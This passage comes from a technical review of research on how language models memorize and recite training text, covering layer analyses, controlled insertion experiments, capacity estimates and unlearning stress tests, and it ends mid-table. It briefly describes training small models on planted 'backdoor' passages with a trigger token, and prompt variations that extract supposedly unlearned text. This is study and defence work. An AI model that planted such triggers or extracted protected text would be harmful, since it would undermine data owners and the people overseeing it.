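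Dentan and colleagues use this to explain the earlier results on lower layers. They found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code. The strict syntax of code creates many direct links between prefix and suffix, which the lower layers can handle. On this account, Stoehr and colleagues had mostly observed guessed text, and their result is unlikely to hold for all memorization.

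This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A high share of code would distort the comparison only if memorized passages contained more code than non-memorized ones, and a single percentage for the whole dataset doesn't show that. Gradients on weights and attention between tokens are different measurements, so both could peak in the lower layers by coincidence. The best examples of head 2 attending to rare words also come from newsletter forms, which are prose. Repeating the gradient analysis on prose alone would show whether the pattern appears without code.

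Dentan and colleagues interpret the short-range attention in the last layers as a sign of reconstruction, in which the model fills in gaps from nearby words. The same pattern would appear if each short group of tokens triggered the next in a chain. We can't tell which explanation is right from attention weights alone.

Their conclusion that recall uses different language abilities from ordinary text has a similar problem, because the method deliberately removes whatever the categories have in common. If the middle layers were essential to both recalled and non-memorized text in the same way, they would get a low score for both. The result therefore can't show that a layer is unimportant for recall, or that ordinary prediction can do without the last layers. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the result helps explain why switching off upper attention layers can reduce memorization with little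 loss of performance, but they describe their evidence as indirect and recommend tests that remove or alter attention separately for guessed and recalled text. They also note that they studied only Pythia and only attention.

The classifier experiment would be cleaner with a control and treatment pair of models. If the classifier labelled a passage as recalled in the treatment model and as non-memorized in the control model, the kind of text couldn't explain the difference, because both models would have processed the same words.

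### Comparing families of models

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. They sampled up to 300,000 sequences from each domain of a model's training data, such as Wikipedia or a programming language, and applied the same 32-token test as Dentan and colleagues.

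Larger models within a family recited a larger share of the sequences, but the rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 is more capable than OLMo 2 but recited a smaller share at the same model size, so more capable models don't always memorize a larger fraction of their data. However, Chen and colleagues calculated each model's rate on its own training corpus, and the corpora differed between families.

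The kind of memorized text also varied between model families. In three sizes of Pythia, about three-quarters of the memorized sequences came from domains that Chen and colleagues class as structural, which include both GitHub code and Enron emails. In OLMo 2, the share was between 40% and 45%. An average over memorized text therefore covers a different mixture in each family, so Dentan and colleagues' concern about code is relevant here too.

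Chen and colleagues also converted the residual stream after each layer into token probabilities, as Du and colleagues did with the addition model. In every model family, probabilities rose slowly through the lower layers and then jumped in the later ones. This happened for both memorized and unmemorized sequences, so the late jump seems to be a general feature of how these models produce output.

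Memorized tokens had higher probabilities in the later layers, often above 50% before the last one. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the sequences. They counted a sequence as memorized only if the model got all 32 tokens right, and as unmemorized only if it got none right, so the memorized group was bound to contain more confident predictions. A fairer comparison would use unseen text that the model predicts with equal confidence, such as counting or familiar phrases. Low probabilities in the lower layers also don't mean the information is missing there, since it may be in a form that the final conversion to probabilities can't decode.

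### Noise and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, at 10% to 50% of the typical size of the values there, and compared the attention heads with those of the undisturbed model. The noise changed the early layers most. Later layers were closer to the undisturbed model, so the models had partly corrected for the noise, but they corrected less on memorized sequences.

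Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorized sequences rely on specific components. But the noise affected every position at the first layer, so the experiment can't identify any such components. A passage stored across many parts of the model could also be more sensitive to noise if the model has to combine those parts precisely. The two groups differ in the kind of text as well as in memorization.

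The effect of noise varied widely between model families. Under the strongest noise, structural text's share of what the model could still recite rose from 74% to 91% in Pythia 12B and from 50% to 91% in OLMo 1 7B. In OLMo 2 32B, it barely changed, from 39.8% to 40.5%. In the first two models, memorized prose was apparently more fragile than code and other structural text. Stoehr and colleagues found that memorized text was harder to disturb than other text, but that finding came from a single small model. The differences between families are a reason not to generalize from either result.

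### Whether different models share memorization heads

In the last experiment, Chen and colleagues did change the models, replacing the output of one attention head with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They then had the model generate the memorized sequence again and measured how much its output changed. They repeated this for every head, using 10,000 memorized sequences per domain for smaller models and 2,500 for larger ones.

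The printed formula for a head's importance counts the tokens that stay the same, which would give the highest scores to the heads that matter least. In an appendix example, a score of 0.15 means that 15% of the tokens changed, so the intended measure is presumably the fraction of tokens that change.

They then compared sets containing the most important fifth of the heads, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 11%.

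| Model | Overlap between sequences in one domain | Overlap between domains | Heads in the top fifth for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 58% | 52% | 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 91% | 21% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models use dedicated heads for each domain, plus a few heads that are crucial for memorization itself. The overlap between domains supports a more modest claim, that some models have no single memorization head for all kinds of text. In Pythia 12B and StarCoder 7B, the overlap was barely above chance, and no head was in the top fifth for every domain.

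The high overlap within domains could be partly an artefact of how tied heads are ordered. In a large model, removing one head often won't change any of the 32 tokens, so many heads will tie with a score of zero. If tied heads fill the top fifth and the program always lists them in the same order, it will select the same heads for every sequence. This would also make the overlap rise with model size, as it mostly does in the table. Breaking ties at random would remove the problem.

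The few heads that mattered in every domain may not be specific to memorization either. Chen and colleagues removed heads only while the models were reciting memorized sequences. A head that the model needs to produce any coherent text would matter in every domain. So would the head that attends to rare words, if it does a general job, as the results from translation models suggest. To find heads specific to memorization, the researchers would have to remove the same heads on unmemorized text too and look for those whose removal harms only recitation.

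Models in the same family had important heads in similar layers, but the distribution differed between families. In Pythia, head importance declined from the lower layers to the upper ones, while OLMo 2 13B also had important heads in its later layers. The three generations of OLMo resembled one another, and StarCoder differed most from the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute these profiles to each family's training recipe. The profiles may reflect how a family handles text in general, for the reason given above, but a head or layer that matters for recall in Pythia may not have a counterpart at the same depth in another family.

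The Pythia profile also seems to conflict with Dentan and colleagues' finding that recalled text is most distinctive in the last layers, perhaps because the two experiments measured different things. Removing a lower head disturbs every layer above it, so its effect on the output can be large even if the head behaves the same way on all text. Dentan and colleagues' method does not detect such a head because it picks out only places where attention differs between kinds of text. A model could therefore depend on general-purpose heads in its lower layers to recite a passage and still show its most distinctive attention patterns in its last layers.

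## Training runs that control what the model has seen

Comparisons between memorized passages and other text can't separate the effects of repetition, predictable wording and kind of text. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting passages they choose into the training data and varying only the number of copies, the order of the words or the stage of training. These experiments are the most direct test of the claim that better models memorize more.

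### Inserting new passages into Pythia's training

Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens each from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, novels and code in recent programming languages. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a second version. The shuffled versions have the same vocabulary but almost no predictable order, so a model can recite them only by memorizing them. The researchers inserted both versions into the training data of treatment models, which continued training from early and late Pythia checkpoints.

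They scored each passage by its verbatim memorization length, which they calculated in four steps:

1. Use every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in the passage as a prompt, leaving out prompts that already contain the next eight tokens.
2. Have the model generate 64 tokens after each prompt by greedy decoding.
3. Count how many of those tokens match the passage before the first error.
4. Take the longest match over all the prompts.

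A 256-token passage yields about 900 prompts, so this measure detects recall that a single prompt would miss. But with that many attempts, a model that hasn't memorized the passage will probably still predict several tokens in a row correctly at least once, so a match of five or ten tokens is weak evidence of memorization.

To choose realistic frequencies, Huang and colleagues took short fragments of text that Pythia models had memorized and counted them in about 10 million training examples. The median fragment appeared about once in 25,000 examples for the 160M model, once in 100,000 for the 2.8B model and once in 110,000 for the 6.9B model, so the larger models had evidently memorized text that was repeated less often. In most of their own experiments, they inserted each passage once every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. But their examples were shorter than Pythia's, so copies were separated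 by only an eighth as much text as they would have been at the same frequency in Pythia's training.

### What a model retains from one exposure

To test a single exposure, Huang and colleagues trained the 80,000-step checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B for 200 more steps, with a passage in the first batch. They tested 16 passages and their shuffled versions. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer carries part of each update into later steps. Even at the peak, with 128 examples per batch, the 6.9B model recited an average of only 12 tokens of the ordinary passages and about five of the shuffled ones.

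The original training run would probably have produced even less recall. A passage contributes a smaller share of each update in a larger batch, and recall of the ordinary passages fell as the researchers increased the batch size. Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, of about twice the original value at that stage.

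Yet Pythia 6.9B can reproduce some text that seems to occur only once in its training data. In a sample of its memorized sequences, 94% appeared at least once in every five million training examples. Huang and colleagues sorted the other 6%, about 150 sequences, by hand into the four kinds described in the first section, mostly templates and variants of other texts. Some of these sequences may also have had several exact copies, since the threshold of once in five million examples is equivalent to about 20 copies in the full set of 98 million.

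A model can still learn from a text it sees only once. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one or eight billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one whose data also included book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts with no copies served as a control. They also removed any documents that matched these texts from the rest of the data.

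After one exposure, the perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more questions correctly on three of the tests. One of these, PopQA, requires the model to generate a short factual answer. Such an answer contains much less information than a 50-token passage, so this result is compatible with the failure to recite passages after one exposure.

The number of copies a model needs also depends on how memorization is measured. For Wikipedia passages, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant difference in loss after four copies, but exact recitation increased only with 16 or more. Sixteen copies is about one for every six billion tokens, while the lower of Huang and colleagues' two usual frequencies was one for every 13 million. A large model can therefore begin to recite text that is repeated far less often than in the Pythia experiments.

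### Near-copies as repetitions

Near-copies of a passage can act as further repetitions of it. Liu and colleagues ran the deletion experiment described in the first section on models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Before the deletion, the largest model completed 175,813 passages and the smallest 76,648. But the share they could still complete afterward was about the same at every size, at most 40%.

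Much of the text that models complete comes in many versions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which replicated the deletion experiment on an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, found many passages that a checkpoint could complete, especially software licences and other boilerplate. Deleting one exact version of a licence leaves all the versions with a different year or copyright holder in the training data.

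Liu and colleagues also made 2,000 near-copies of each of three recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. Each text was about 250 tokens long. They then trained existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters further on the near-copies, without showing them the originals.

One method replaced tokens at random positions with random tokens. Even with about half the tokens replaced, the smallest model could complete the original text verbatim. Another method kept short chunks of the text intact and filled the rest with random tokens. Most models failed with 25-token chunks, and only some succeeded with 100-token chunks. The first method probably worked better because each altered version spans the whole passage, so the model can combine versions to recover the missing tokens, while a chunk gives it little information about what comes before or after.

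The model in a sense reconstructed the article, but this doesn't mean it predicted the text from general language ability, because the altered versions together contained all of it. A test for exact copies alone would wrongly class the result as generalization.

Paraphrased copies can also teach a model different things from exact ones. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on paraphrases of invented biographies, which included details such as birthplace, university and email address. When the prompt contained only a person's name, the 8B model trained on paraphrases recalled the details better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times. Recall from exact copies depended more on the original context. Attacks that supplied the most surrounding text were nearly 100% accurate after 16 copies, but accuracy dropped significantly when they supplied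 only the name.

Paraphrases didn't always help. Models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, couldn't answer the original questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Models that had seen a WinoGrande question as multiple choice did worse on its fill-in-the-blank version than on questions they had never seen. So the *Harry Potter* sentence, which Pythia recalled from many altered prompts, may not be typical.

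### Later checkpoints memorize longer passages

To test whether better models memorize more, Huang and colleagues continued training from Pythia's checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. The 160M model saw each passage 40 times and the 2.8B model 20 times. For each model size, all three checkpoints had the same learning rate and starting optimizer state, so neither could explain a difference between checkpoints.

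Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the ordinary passages, at both insertion frequencies. The 2.8B model also memorized longer stretches than the 160M model with half as many exposures. These results support the claim that better models memorize more of a text than weaker models that have seen it equally often.

Shuffled passages were usually harder to memorize than ordinary ones, although the gap was smaller when the passages appeared more often. The exception, which Huang and colleagues don't explain, was the 2.8B model at step 10,000, at both frequencies. Their general finding is an average over a small number of checkpoints, so one exception in six is a reason to treat the finding as only a tendency.

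Shuffled text is harder to recite, but this doesn't rule out the hypothesis that a model looks up a passage by its rare words. A shuffled passage has the same rare words as the original, so the two would be equally easy to recite if finding the passage were the only difficulty. But the model also has to retain the order of the words, which is partly predictable in ordinary language.

### Why predictable text takes fewer bits

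In information theory, the more predictable a token is, the less information it takes to identify it. If a model assigns the correct next token a probability of *p*, identifying that token takes −log₂ *p* more bits, which is one bit for a probability of one-half and three bits for one-eighth.

For illustration, suppose a passage consists of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Encoding it takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, per token, which is about 780 bits in total. If the passage is instead ordinary prose that the model already predicts at an average of 3 bits per token, it takes only 150 bits, because the model's general knowledge of the language supplies the rest.

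Reciting a passage should take somewhat less than these totals, because greedy decoding requires only that the correct token rank first. Where it already does, the model doesn't need to memorize anything more. Shuffled passages also take less to memorize than random tokens, because common words are still common in them. This may be one reason why the model recited only about two and a half times as much ordinary text as shuffled text after one exposure, although the illustration implies that shuffled text takes five times as much to memorize.

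The same reasoning can explain why later checkpoints are better at memorizing prose. If an early checkpoint predicts the 50-token passage at 5 bits per token and a later one at 3, the later one needs 150 bits of information instead of 250. This reasoning can't explain why later checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of shuffled text, because better prediction of word order hardly helps there.

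Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn a general way to store arbitrary sequences, perhaps from web addresses, identifiers and the digits of π. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with random bits support this, since their models memorized a second set of sequences faster than the first. Alternatively, early checkpoints may lose more of a passage between exposures because they are still changing quickly. Measuring recall right after each exposure and again just before the next would help distinguish learning from forgetting.

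### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random text to measure how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence contained 704 bits. Since there was no pattern to learn, any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization.

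As the dataset grew, the total number of bits a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision didn't store anything. A model with 6.9 million parameters could memorize about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 of these sequences.

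For real text, Morris and colleagues separate what they call unintended memorization from generalization. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorization of *x* = log₂ [*p*_trained(*x*) / *p*_reference(*x*)], or zero if the reference model predicts *x* better

For example, if the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 20, the trained model has memorized 130 bits of it. This measure is close to the graded version of the counterfactual definition. However, the reference model's much larger training set includes the smaller trained model's data, so the reference model may have memorized some of the passage too, which would make the measure too low.

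Lack of capacity probably does not explain why shuffled passages were harder to memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Pythia 160M could store about 576 million bits, and a shuffled passage of 256 tokens takes at most 4,000. Huang and colleagues inserted no more than ten passages per run, so even the shuffled ones would have filled less than 0.01% of that capacity. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and a language model also needs its weights for other things, but the margin is large enough that these caveats are unlikely to matter.

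The model was more likely limited by how much it could learn from each exposure. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each batch, so with a dataset of eight million sequences, the model saw each one about 256 times. It still stored only a little over half as many bits as it did from smaller datasets. They expected the total to keep rising with more training. A capacity estimate therefore describes how much a model can eventually store, but doesn't predict how many repetitions a passage needs.

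### Why more training data can reduce memorization

Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on real text without duplicates memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, the models memorized less of each passage and predicted new text better. When trained on the largest datasets, they completed training passages at almost exactly the same rate as unseen ones. The researchers attribute all the remaining successful extractions to generalization.

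That conclusion is about verbatim recitation of text without duplicates. In some of their models, the loss still distinguished training passages from new ones very accurately even though none of the training passages could be extracted, so the models had retained something about them.

Wei and colleagues found a similar effect of data size in much larger models. They inserted the same texts the same number of times into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. The 8B model trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it as a way to reduce the risk from sensitive data. When corpus size and number of copies were the same, the 8B models memorized more than the 1B models.

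The model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less, though it is presumably the better language model. This is consistent with the result for later Pythia checkpoints, because Huang and colleagues kept the frequency of the passages constant, while the larger corpus made each passage five times rarer. Whether better models memorize more therefore depends on what made them better. Larger models memorized more in both sets of experiments. More training increases memorization if the passage keeps appearing at the same rate, but reduces it if the number of copies is fixed and the rest of the added text is different.

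The standard and perturbed models performed equally well on tests of general ability. Memorizing the inserted texts therefore did no measurable harm to the perturbed models, and the standard models reached the same ability without those texts. But the inserted texts made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens, and both versions could memorize passages from the rest of the data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model could reach the same ability without memorizing anything.

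### Whether memorization begins before language ability matures

Eichin and colleagues use Pythia 1B to challenge the idea that memorization develops only after a model has learned the language. One might expect that order if memorization depends on predicting most of the words from general knowledge. They selected 32 recited passages (more than five copies in the training data) and 32 recollected ones (five or fewer). Two control groups of the same size had similar numbers of copies but couldn't be extracted from the final model. They excluded code and repetitive passages.

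The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls after about 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost twice the share for the controls.

For comparison, Eichin and colleagues used BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of nearly identical sentences. Scores first levelled off at around step 10,000 according to the paper's results, or step 5,000 according to its discussion. The losses separated before either point. The researchers conclude that memorization develops alongside or even before basic language ability.

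The early separation is weak evidence of memorization, at least for recollected passages. Pythia processed 1,024 examples per step, so by step 1,000 it had seen about 1% of its 98 million training examples. If copies were scattered at random, a passage with five copies had about a 5% chance of having appeared by then. Most of the recollected passages must therefore have been easier to predict from the start, or the model had learned from near-copies that the count missed. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' explanation of apparent memorization from a single exposure.

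Repeated passages are a stronger case, because one with thousands of copies would have appeared several times by step 256, though one with 100 copies probably wouldn't have. A simple classifier using measurements from step 256 predicted which passages the final model would memorize with 67% to 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is another hint that the groups differed in more than memorization. A better test would insert randomly chosen passages, as Huang and colleagues did, and record when the treatment model's loss diverged from the control model's.

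The results count against the strong view that memorization requires mature language ability. At step 10,000, after seeing only about a tenth of its data, the model could already predict most tokens of the memorized passages. But the results are consistent with a weaker view, that language ability helps at every stage. A model may know a lot of grammar well before its BLiMP score levels off. BLiMP also doesn't test knowledge of facts or familiar phrases, which would make a passage easier to predict. And a model may start to memorize early and still get better at it later, as Huang and colleagues found.

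The improvement may not be steady. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily between 10% and 20% of the way through training. They suggest that an earlier model lacks the representations to encode a passage, while a later one has less spare capacity. Huang and colleagues used checkpoints at roughly 1%, 7% and 56% of Pythia's training, so they would have missed a peak in that period.

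### How other training data overwrites repeated passages

Memorizing a passage early isn't enough if later training erases it. Eichin and colleagues estimated this effect from the simulated training updates described earlier. The change in a passage's loss due to one part of an update is

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the update and the direction that would reduce the loss on the passage fastest. The cosine is 1 if the update points in exactly that direction, 0 if it doesn't change the loss on the passage, and negative if it increases that loss.

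For updates from a passage's own text, the average cosine was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for controls. New copies of recited passages were therefore more efficient than new copies of control passages at pushing the model towards reciting their text. For updates from other training data, the cosine for recited passages turned negative at around step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, while for the other groups it stayed near zero.

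Eichin and colleagues conclude that other data constantly overwrites recited passages, so the model needs repeated copies to restore them. The overwriting was concentrated in the lower layers and was weaker in larger models. In their account, a few copies are enough for recollected passages because other updates leave alone the part of the model these passages occupy. But the control passages also had a cosine near zero. If many recollected passages are simply predictable text, other training wouldn't erase the model's ability to complete them, because that ability comes from other training.

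The estimates are approximate because Pythia's developers didn't publish the optimizer's internal state. The simulation leaves out the part of each update that carries over from earlier steps and estimates how the optimizer scales the updates for individual weights.

Wei and colleagues tested forgetting directly by training six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model that had seen them throughout training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training.

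These models can't show whether an early model is worse at memorizing or only has longer to forget, because the design doesn't separate the two. Checkpoints saved during training suggest that forgetting matters, because memorization declined after the copies stopped. The tests may also have missed some of the memorization that remained. Wei and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds, and a text that a model can no longer recite may still be easier for it to relearn.

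### Switching off one attention head

In Pythia models with up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head stopped most recitation. Eichin and colleagues took the three attention layers that responded most similarly to different recited passages and set the weights of one head at a time to zero. Zeroing most heads made little difference, but after they zeroed head 0 in the first layer, only five recited passages and one recollected passage out of 64 could still be extracted.

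The average loss on the control passages rose by about 0.25. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 28%, a substantial decline in performance on ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues nevertheless describe this as leaving large parts of the model intact.

The extraction test also makes the effect on memorized text look more specific than it may be, because it requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If switching off the head caused independent errors in only 7% of tokens, about six of the 64 passages would still pass, the same number as in the experiment. A general disturbance could therefore produce this result without removing any stored passage, although the actual errors may have followed a different pattern. To test for this, the researchers could measure the drop in accuracy token by token and compare it with the drop on unmemorized text that the model had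 predicted with equal confidence.

A more selective intervention did less damage. Eichin and colleagues removed individual weights rather than a whole head, choosing those that had most helped the model learn the 64 memorized passages. Pythia 1B stopped reciting the passages when they removed as few as one in 50,000 of its weights, not counting the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors. The smaller interventions raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. But they chose the weights and tested the result using the same passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether other memorized passages depend on those weights too.

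Neither experiment included a broad test of general ability. Eichin and colleagues ran BLiMP on every training checkpoint but report no score for the altered models, and they acknowledge that the effects on other predictions are unclear. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, they found no single head whose removal had a comparable effect, perhaps because several heads do the same job.

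## Unlearning chosen passages and testing with altered prompts

To stop a trained model from reciting certain passages, a developer can list them and search for a change to the weights that prevents the model from reproducing them. The change should leave the model's other abilities unchanged. It also has to work when the prompt differs from a passage's exact prefix, because a model can often recall a passage from a differently worded prompt.

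### Raising the loss on the unwanted passage

Ordinary training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent goes the other way. If *L* is the average loss on the suffix and η is the step size, each weight changes by

*w* ← *w* + η ∂*L*/∂*w*

The loss has no upper limit because the probability of the correct token can always get smaller, so the formula doesn't stop the unlearning once the model has forgotten the passage. Further training steps can ruin the model's predictions on other text.

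To limit this damage, Stoehr and colleagues minimized the two-part objective from their gradient analysis:

objective = −*L*(memorized passage) + *D*(other passages)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on non-memorized passages have moved from the original ones.

Stoehr and colleagues compared three ways of training GPT-Neo 125M for ten optimization steps: updating all the weights, only the 0.1% with the largest gradients (sparse fine-tuning), or a random 0.1%. They wanted the exact match on memorized passages to fall from 50 tokens to zero while the model kept its original 50-token continuations of the other passages.

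Sparse fine-tuning reduced recitation more than updating all the weights did, and it changed the other continuations less. Updating random weights didn't work. Even the best version changed some other continuations, and Stoehr and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to remove memorized passages without affecting other text.

The failure of random weights shows that the choice of weights matters, but not that the chosen weights store the passage. The chosen weights are those for which a small step changes the loss most, so changing them would probably also work best for making the model worse at a passage it had never memorized. Running the same comparison on non-memorized passages would show whether memorized text is easier to target.

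The measure of harm is also strict, because a tiny change in probabilities can make the model continue a non-memorized passage differently but equally well.

Stoehr and colleagues also tried replacing a memorized suffix with an alternative that the model had generated when they changed one token of the prefix. This was harder than unlearning, probably because any wrong token is enough to break a recitation, while a replacement requires the model to produce particular text.

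### Pruning neurons

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Neuron pruning removes the contributions of neurons that seem important for a passage.

Huang and colleagues tested a version that searches for these neurons over 1,000 optimization steps, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and then removes 0.1% of the model's neurons. It lowered "self-accuracy" by 24.8 percentage points and "neg-accuracy" by 9.4. The paper doesn't define these terms, which presumably mean accuracy on the passage being removed and accuracy on other passages. If so, accuracy on other passages fell by more than a third as much as accuracy on the target.

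### The stress test

Huang and colleagues applied gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning and neuron pruning to 90 passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. For the first two, they used Stoehr and colleagues' code and settings. They then tested each passage with its original 50-token prefix and with about 1,000 altered prompts of two kinds:

- **Position changes.** Some prompts continued past the prefix and included up to 20 tokens of the suffix. Others left out the beginning of the prefix and kept at least its last 21 tokens.
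- **Word changes.** Each prompt replaced one word, or one run of digits or characters, with a similar one. ChatGPT supplied about ten alternatives for each word.

For each kind of change, they recorded the longest match with the memorized text that any prompt produced. The table gives the average length in tokens, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Original prompt | Best position change | Best word change |
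|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 ± 18 | 35 ± 15 | 31 ± 21 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 ± 20 | 36 ± 16 | 34 ± 21 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 ± 4 | 14 ± 8 | 11 ± 10 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model could recite 22% of the passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the altered ones. One example is a notice on Californian court opinions that begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED". After gradient ascent, the model garbled the rest of the notice when given the original prompt. When the researchers replaced "NOT TO BE" with "stay", the model recited the rest in full.

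Huang and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly stop a model from reciting a passage after one particular prefix, but don't completely remove the memorized information.

### How much of the increase is surviving memory

The comparison is uneven because the original score comes from one prompt and the altered score is the best of many. If each altered prompt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 500 would work 99% of the time. The set of position changes also includes the original prompt, so its best score can't be lower than the original score.

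Taking the best result is reasonable for judging a safeguard, since someone trying to extract a passage can try many prompts and needs only one to work. It is less useful for measuring how much the model still remembers, which would also require the average result over the altered prompts, or the best result from the same prompts before unlearning. The researchers' published examples include the original model's output for altered prompts, but the table doesn't.

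Another concern is that some position changes put part of the answer in the prompt. Those tokens evidently didn't count towards the score, because if they had, every passage would have scored at least 20, and the average for pruning was 14. But they still make the rest of the answer easier to predict. In the court example, one prompt ends at "rule 8.11", and the model has to supply "15(b)" and the remaining text. The number 8.1115 and the phrase "certified for publication" both appear earlier in the prompt, so the model could copy much of the answer.

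This problem should not affect the rise from 22% to 56%. Huang and colleagues define full recitation as a match of 50 tokens, and a prompt that contains 20 tokens of the suffix leaves only 30 to match. The full recitations must therefore have come from shortened prefixes or changed words.

The unlearning failed for 22% of the passages even with unaltered prompts. Altered prompts recovered another 34% of all the passages, or about 44% of those that had seemed to be gone. More optimization steps might have removed more of them, but with more damage to the rest of the model.

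The original score may also understate what the model remembered. In another example, where the suffix contains a long hexadecimal code, the original prompt produced the wrong first character after gradient ascent, which gives an exact match of zero. But the output then included 21 consecutive characters of the memorized code. The model could not have guessed a sequence that long, so it must have retained it from this passage or from other files containing the same code.

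The scores for pruning are especially hard to interpret. If the drop of 24.8 points in self-accuracy means that the model still predicted about 75% of the suffix tokens when given the correct text before each one, a typical run before the first error would be only about three tokens, close to the average match of four. Pruning may therefore have introduced scattered errors and left most of the passage in place. On the other hand, a best match of 11 or 14 tokens out of so many attempts could be ordinary prediction. Huang and colleagues also report that the pruned model often produced repetitive text for altered prompts, and it repeated a saying about travel and reading even when given the unaltered opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet. Low scores can therefore result from damage to the model, even if it hasn't forgotten anything.

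### A control for surviving memory

A model that never trained on a passage could also complete part of it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 160M, the control model predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens. The stress test has no such control, because GPT-Neo 125M has no counterpart trained without the 90 passages.

The same researchers' control and treatment models would have allowed a better test. They could have unlearned an inserted passage from the treatment model, then given the same altered prompts to three models: the treatment model before unlearning, the treatment model after it, and the control model. If each score is the best match over all the prompts,

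surviving share = (after − control) / (before − control)

Suppose the treatment model matches 50 tokens of the passage before unlearning and 30 after it, and the control model matches 10. Then half of what the treatment model learned from the passage has survived. If the control model also matched 30, unlearning would have removed everything the treatment model learned from the passage, even though a 30-token match looks like a failure. The researchers should also apply the unlearning method to the control model to see how much of the drop comes from general damage.

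Without this control, the stress test doesn't measure how much memory survives. The increase in full recitations is still good evidence that gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning left some of it intact. A model that predicts a quarter of the tokens correctly would rarely get 50 in a row by ordinary prediction, except in very formulaic text. The test is much weaker evidence on whether removing memorized text must harm a model. Huang and colleagues mostly cite earlier work for the loss of general ability, and their only measurements of it are the accuracy figures for pruning.

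### Protecting other text while choosing weights to remove

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization, including a new one called BalancedSubnet. This method trains a mask that marks the individual weights a model needs to recite the listed passages, with a penalty for marking weights that the model also needs for other text. It then removes the marked weights rather than whole neurons. A simpler version, Subnet, has no penalty.

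The researchers developed the method on small models, including four-layer ones trained on Wikipedia text. To know what these models had memorized, they inserted altered passages into the training data. "Noise" passages had small random changes to their tokens. "Backdoor" passages had a trigger token followed by a single token repeated to the end.

BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of the noise passages from 13% to zero, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. It also reduced recitation of the backdoor passages from 100% to zero, but perplexity rose from 63.2 to 71.9.

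They then applied the methods to two Pythia models, using a published list of 505 memorized passages for each. The table shows each model's perplexity and the share of passages it still reproduced. Slimming and hard concrete are methods for choosing neurons to prune.

| Method | What it removes | Pythia 2.8B: recited, perplexity | Pythia 6.9B: recited, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.5%, 21.98 | 89.3%, 19.46 |
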